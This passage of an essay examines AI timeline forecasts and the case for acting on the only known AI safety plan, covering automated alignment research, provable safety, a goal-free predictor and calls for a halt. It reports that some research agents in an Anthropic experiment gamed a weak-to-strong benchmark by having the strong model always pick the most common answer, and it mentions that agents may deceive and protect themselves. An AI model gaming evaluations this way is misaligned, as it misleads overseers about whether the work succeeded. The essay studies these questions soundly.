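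METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the latest models fail relatively few of them. If a model can do nearly everything in the test, the curve has to extend beyond the data, and the upper end of the estimate becomes almost arbitrary. Stronger models have come out since, so this has probably become worse. The human times are also less reliable for the longest tasks. They may be too low, because people had at most eight hours and the average leaves out those who failed.

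METR also says that the results depend on which tasks one chooses. In 2025 it compared several fields and found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. The results also depend on the required success rate. In early 2026 the best released models could complete tasks of only about an hour if they had to succeed 80% of the time.

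METR's measure has rivals. Estimates from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, gave horizons almost four times as long in early 2026, but a similar doubling time of about five months. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index, and forecasters can still use models of effective compute. These rivals support the claim that AI has been improving quickly and steadily. They are weaker evidence of how close it is to replacing a researcher, because the fourfold difference in level equals about ten months of progress at that rate. Most benchmarks also leave out work that is hard to define precisely or hard to score, much as the studies behind Cotra's figure for algorithms did.

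METR's measure is better than what forecasters had in 2020, but they still have to guess what level AI must reach on it. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI would seriously speed up its own development at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months, but that this might correspond to a very different number on METR's scale. Cotra had the same difficulty with the brain.

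### What the record of forecasts adds

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

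Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most people, but he predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

These errors aren't independent, because one unexpected development, such as the success of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, could have made nearly all of the predictions too low at once. Eighteen months of rapid progress is therefore closer to one observation than to dozens, and the misses are not the overwhelming evidence of bias that as many independent errors in one direction would be. They are still a reason to move a similar forecast somewhat earlier, especially if the forecaster used the same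 trends as the people who missed. They are a weaker guide to dates for general AI, since Todd could score only predictions that had already come due.

### Widening a forecast that rests on one model

A cautious reader might keep the model's median and widen the range around it, but being unsure of a model is no reason to expect AI later than it predicts. Humbali disagrees, and says that the more uncertain we are, the later our median should be. Yudkowsky answers with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. Although that forecast is extremely spread out, it implies a probability of about 99% that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which is very confident.

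It is better to give each input a range of values. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that Cotra's model should use ranges that can change over time, rather than single values, for the rate of algorithmic progress and the price of computation. Suppose Cotra had considered it equally likely that effective compute would grow 2.5-fold, 5-fold or 10-fold a year. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude would then take 30, 17 or 12 years. The chance of getting there by 2032 would be one in three, whereas the single rate of 2.5 makes it look nearly impossible. Using ranges would also have shown her which number most needed more research.

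A forecaster with only one dataset can't use the spread within it to decide how wide a range to give. The six classifiers in Hernandez and Brown's study fitted a smooth curve, so a statistician would have calculated a fairly narrow range for the rate. The larger uncertainty was whether image classifiers were a good guide to other AI. To judge that, a forecaster has to ask how the data came to exist and which way this would bias it. Cotra asked this and thought of reasons why progress on the real target might be slower. But researchers also had more left to improve there, which could make progress faster, and this turned out to matter more.

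The catch-all should also cover errors in both directions. Cotra's 10% covered the possibility that AI would take more computation than any anchor implied, but not the possibility that AI would arrive sooner by a route outside the model. Her best guess gave an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Someone who trusted the model only 60% would have said 25% if they thought the chance was 35% in the case where the model was wrong, or 13% if they thought it was 5% in that case. No calculation can settle whether 35% or 5% was right, but writing the number down at least lets readers see a judgement that they could not see in the model's forecast alone.

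Finally, a forecaster can test a model against results that will arrive soon. Yudkowsky argued that anyone whose model is good enough to predict "2050" should also be able to make bold predictions about the next few years. That is too strict, since a wide forecast of a distant date needn't imply much about next year, but a model's inputs often do. Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress implied that the computation needed for a given result would fall by less than half between 2020 and 2022. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, correctly guessed that her rate was too slow.

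## Should one act on the only known option?

A forecaster only has to estimate how likely a method is to be correct, but someone with a budget or a deadline has to decide how to act on that estimate. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, two attitudes that people in this position tend to confuse. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means developing it, testing it and applying it to new cases.

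Scientists often develop a theory without accepting it. According to Whitt's *Theory Pursuit*, for most of the nineteenth century many chemists worked on developing John Dalton's atomic theory but declined to accept it.

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, compare choosing what to pursue with making an investment. A researcher weighs what a project might achieve, and how likely it is to succeed, against its cost. The best investment may be unlikely to succeed. Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on a disease. Testing the leading idea would cost $7 million and has a 10% chance of producing a cure. Four other ideas would each cost $1 million to test and have a 1% chance. The foundation has the best chance of a cure, about 13%, if it tests the leading idea and three of the others, even though the leading idea will probably fail and takes 70% of the money.

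Laudan's own rule was that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is solving problems faster than any of its rivals. This lets scientists back a promising new tradition that hasn't achieved much yet. But a tradition with no rivals passes the test automatically, even if it is barely progressing. The philosopher von Eckardt (1990) criticised the rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, with cognitive science particularly in mind. Fodor had defended that field's central assumption as the only one available.

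### Belief and pursuit in the string theory debate

In *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, Cabrera (2021) attributes much of the quarrel over string theory to confusion between believing a theory and pursuing it. When physicists say they "trust" the theory, they may mean that it is probably true, or only that it deserves more work. Critics also confuse the two. Cabrera quotes the mathematician Peter Woit, who is surprised that leading theorists respond to the theory's lack of predictions by believing in it instead of giving it up. Theorists could also keep working on the theory without believing it.

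Cabrera accepts the proof that a failed search for rivals can support a theory, but doubts that such a failure will often justify believing the theory. He would instead use the argument to justify further work on it. If string theory is the only serious attempt to unify the forces of nature, and nothing shows that they can't be unified, physicists have a good reason to keep working on it despite its problems. The existence of one or two rivals also matters less here, since it hardly weakens the case for working on a theory.

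Cabrera rejects the rule that an idea deserves pursuit once its probability passes some low threshold, perhaps 10% or 20%. Scientists reasonably work with models they know to be false, such as one that treats the ocean as infinitely deep. The effort required also matters, and nobody should pursue a theory whose equations would take ten million years to write down.

This diagnosis fits some participants better than others. At a 2015 meeting in Munich, Dawid explicitly said that his arguments give reasons to believe string theory, so he understands the difference and wants the stronger conclusion. But many physicists seem to have moved towards Cabrera's position. IAI's *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* reports that people now often defend work on the theory as worth pursuing and say less about its chances of being correct.

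Cabrera's proposal doesn't specify how much work the theory deserves. The physicist Lee Smolin, one of the best-known critics of string theory, agrees that it is worth studying and mainly complains that it gets too much of the attention. If, as Oriti suspects, the rivals look weak because few people have worked on them, the lack of a strong rival is a poor answer to Smolin's complaint.

### When a decision is due

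People who act on the only known option usually argue that a decision is due, doing nothing is also a choice, and nobody has better information, so they should use what they have. This is often right. A doctor with a dying patient and one untested drug can't wait for a full theory of the disease. But in other cases, the best information available may be a reason not to carry out even the best available plan.

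For the team that plans to have a weaker model monitor its new one, suppose releasing the new model gains 10 points if the plan works and loses 20 if it fails, while waiting scores 0. If the plan has a 60% chance of working, the expected value of a release is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the team should wait. A release makes sense only if the plan has more than a two-thirds chance of working. But if waiting would lose 5 points, perhaps because a competitor would release something worse in the meantime, the team should release at 60%, since −2 is better than −5. People who give a weak plan the same chance of working may therefore disagree about whether to act on it because they disagree about how bad waiting would be.

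The team can also hedge, for example by releasing the model to a few hundred customers first. Or it could pay someone to look for a better plan.

### Paying for a search

Suppose the team has a fixed budget, and compares spending all of it on the known plan with spending a fifth of it on finding another. It assumes that:

- with the whole budget, the known plan has a 30% chance of working
- with four-fifths of the budget, it has a 27% chance
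- the other fifth has a 20% chance of finding a second plan, and covers the cost of developing it
- if the known plan fails, a second plan has a 30% chance of working
- the team can tell which plan works, so it succeeds if either of them does.

Putting everything into the known plan gives a 30% chance of success. Doing the search as well gives 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 31.4%. Searching is slightly better, although it will find nothing four times out of five. The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows by changing one at a time.

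| What changes | Everything on the known plan | A fifth on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 31.4% |
| The search has only a 10% chance of finding a second plan | 30% | 29.2% |
| A second plan has only a 10% chance of working if the first fails | 30% | 28.5% |
| The smaller budget cuts the known plan's chance to 24% | 30% | 28.6% |
| The known plan has a 10% chance (9% with the smaller budget) | 10% | 14.5% |
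| The known plan has a 60% chance (54% with the smaller budget) | 60% | 56.8% |

With the other numbers fixed, the search is not worthwhile if its chance of finding a second plan is below about 14%, if that plan's chance of working is below about 20.5%, or if the smaller budget cuts the known plan's chance of working below about 25.5%. If the smaller budget always reduces the known plan's chance by a tenth of its original value, the search is worthwhile whenever that chance starts below about 39%. The case for searching is therefore stronger when the only known plan is weaker.

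Searching for alternatives is worth more when nobody has searched thoroughly. After a long search that found nothing, another attempt is less likely to succeed. If the failure suggests that the problem is intractable, waiting may be better than spending money on either the known method or another search.

The last assumption in the list is the most doubtful for AI safety. A safety plan can seem to work until a model becomes capable enough to get around it, and a second plan is less useful to a team that can't tell whether a plan is working.

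### Using AI to make AI safe

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, reviewed the known ways to align AI systems more capable than people, which means getting them to reliably do what their operators ask. Companies at the time trained models on people's ratings of their answers, which works only while people can judge the answers. They planned to take this method as far as it would go, then use AI systems to help supervise and align stronger ones. Aschenbrenner called this probably the closest thing to a plausible plan, but he found it embarrassing that nobody had a better one and said it should have been "Plan B or Plan E".

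He didn't infer from the lack of alternatives that the plan would work, or from the lack of progress that alignment had no solution. He accepted an estimate that about 300 people were working on alignment full time, compared with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers overall. That much effort wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4, so he thought its failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence that it can't be solved. This is a good argument, and for the same reason the field's failure to find a second plan was very weak evidence that the first would work.

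The plan now has some direct evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which a weak model trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The strong model scores 0 if it ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it performs as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

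The agents' best method also did well on tasks they hadn't seen, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training systems, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some of the agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model always choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these cases.

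Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave similar agents ten known problems, including deception and flattery, that public tests can measure. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose measurable problems partly for safety, because a research agent's mistakes could go unnoticed in work that people can't judge well.

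Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, which includes designing the tests. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for present AI. The agents of 2026 were running experiments against tests that people had designed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes measuring the success of alignment research as enormously challenging, even though some failures are now easy to measure. The plan therefore works best where people can score the results, but companies wanted it for work that people can't score.

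### Proofs as "the only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) present a rival plan as the only option in *Provably safe systems: The only path to controllable AGI*, where AGI means general AI. They want powerful computers to run only software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets set safety requirements. AI could write the software and find the proof, and a short, trusted program would check the proof. For example, a machine that makes DNA would not operate without a proof of safety.

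Part of Tegmark and Omohundro's case for relying on proof is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something that is provably impossible. The rest of their case is that the other approaches fall short. Training on people's ratings makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it, so an attacker can still bring it out. Careful companies can't restrain people who run open models on their own machines, and passing tests for known risks doesn't show that there are no others. Tegmark and Omohundro say that supporters of other approaches owe a detailed explanation of how they "guarantee success".

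The argument rules out the alternatives only if the standard is a guarantee. If only a proof counts as a guarantee, proof is the only path almost by definition. The paper makes this narrow claim in its abstract, but later says that the approach is likely the only way to avoid existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The broader claim is much harder to support, because a system could be safe enough without anyone being able to prove it, as most bridges are.

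Tegmark and Omohundro support the stronger claim with a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. But this inference requires that no proof exists, and usually we know only that nobody has found one. The theorem also applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

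Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged in 2023 that some parts of their plan didn't exist yet. They correctly expected that AI would soon transform theorem proving. This makes the proofs much easier to find, but someone still has to define mathematically what it would mean for an AI to be safe for people. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier requirements, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Having these easier places to start is a good reason to pursue their approach, and it would be just as good a reason if there were several other paths.

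### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely events are without pursuing goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presents it as a safer path and doesn't claim that it is the only one. He and his colleagues argue against the main alternative, AI agents, because they think agents may learn to deceive people and protect themselves. But they also give reasons to expect that their own system would be safe.

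*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns those reasons into a formal argument. The proposed training data would record most text as something a particular person claimed, so that the predictor learns to explain people's goals without adopting them. Training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. A predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few of the possible predictors do that, and training doesn't favour them, so under the paper's assumptions it is very unlikely to produce one.

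The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data labelling must achieve, but they don't give a finished procedure for it. Their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from Bengio's organisation LawZero, adds that the argument doesn't by itself cover agents built on top of the predictor, and says that the paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions. Critics worry that the system will be too expensive to keep up with the leading models and will arrive too late to matter.

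According to Fortune (2026), Bengio doesn't think any technical solution is enough alone, because people could misuse even a safe method. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats the predictor as one part of a larger system with independent checks. Since a Scientist AI could also review what ordinary agents propose to do, a company could combine it with the plan Aschenbrenner described, although the two compete for money and researchers.

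### Halting development

Calls to halt AI development rely more on the failure of other plans. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Tegmark co-founded, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. MIRI wants governments to intervene because it sees no workable method.

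Ruling out the alternatives supports a halt better than it supports a technical plan. If every known method would probably fail, a plan that uses one of them would probably fail too, whereas not building the system avoids the danger without a method. In the team's example, a halt corresponds to waiting, and it also gives people more time to search for a method that would work.

Supporters of a halt still have to show that governments could detect secret training runs, hold an agreement together for as long as it takes to find a safe method, and recognise when to end the halt. The claim that nobody knows a safe method makes a halt more desirable, but it is not evidence that governments could do any of these things.

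### How should a field divide its effort?

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members between competing methods. Suppose ten researchers working on the leading method have a 50% chance of success, and nine would have a 49% chance. One researcher working on a second method would have an 8% chance. If the two methods' chances are independent, moving one researcher to the second method raises the chance that at least one method succeeds from 50% to 53%. But nobody will move if every researcher picks the method most likely to succeed.

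Kitcher argued that ambition can help divide researchers among methods. Suppose the people working on a method share a prize equally if it succeeds. If ten people work on the leading method, which has a 50% chance of success, each can expect 5% of a prize. The tenth would do better working alone on the second method, which has an 8% chance. Researchers who want credit may therefore spread out more sensibly than researchers who care only about backing the method most likely to succeed.

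The model assumes that everyone knows what the methods are, how likely each is to succeed, and how much an extra person would help. It divides people among known methods, so it can't determine how many should look for one that nobody has thought of.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman dropped the assumption that scientists know each method's chance of success. The scientists in his simulations choose between two methods, one of which is better. Each uses whichever method looks better so far and shares the results with connected colleagues. In a well-connected group, a few unlucky results can lead everyone to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were right more often. Groups whose members began with strong opinions were also right more often. Groups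 with both features did worse than groups with only one, because their members could keep disagreeing for too long.

Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the early 1980s and turned out to be right.

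Later work found the result to be less general than it first seemed. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) tried a wider range of settings and found that fewer connections helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small experiments and little difference between the methods. Frey and Šešelja changed several of the model's other assumptions and found that the effect of connections varied greatly with the circumstances. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) found that scientists who choose for themselves explore too little, because each can learn from risky experiments that others run.

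AI safety looks more like the hard cases, because the field is small and its results are noisy. Early agreement on one plan is therefore more worrying than it would be in a large field with decisive experiments. However, Zollman's simulated scientists can always choose the better method, while AI safety researchers may have only bad options.

Anthropic's experiment with nine research agents is a small real example. The agents shared their findings on a forum, and Anthropic gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point. They scored about four times as high as the human researchers. Without the different starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas and scored almost three times as high as the humans. Detailed instructions on how to work also hurt their progress.

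Unlike people, these agents have no careers to risk, so a field can assign some of them to unfashionable ideas without relying on ambition or prizes. Anthropic thinks evaluating the results could then become the main bottleneck. If the evaluators all prefer the default, they may reject a good alternative even after an agent has found it.
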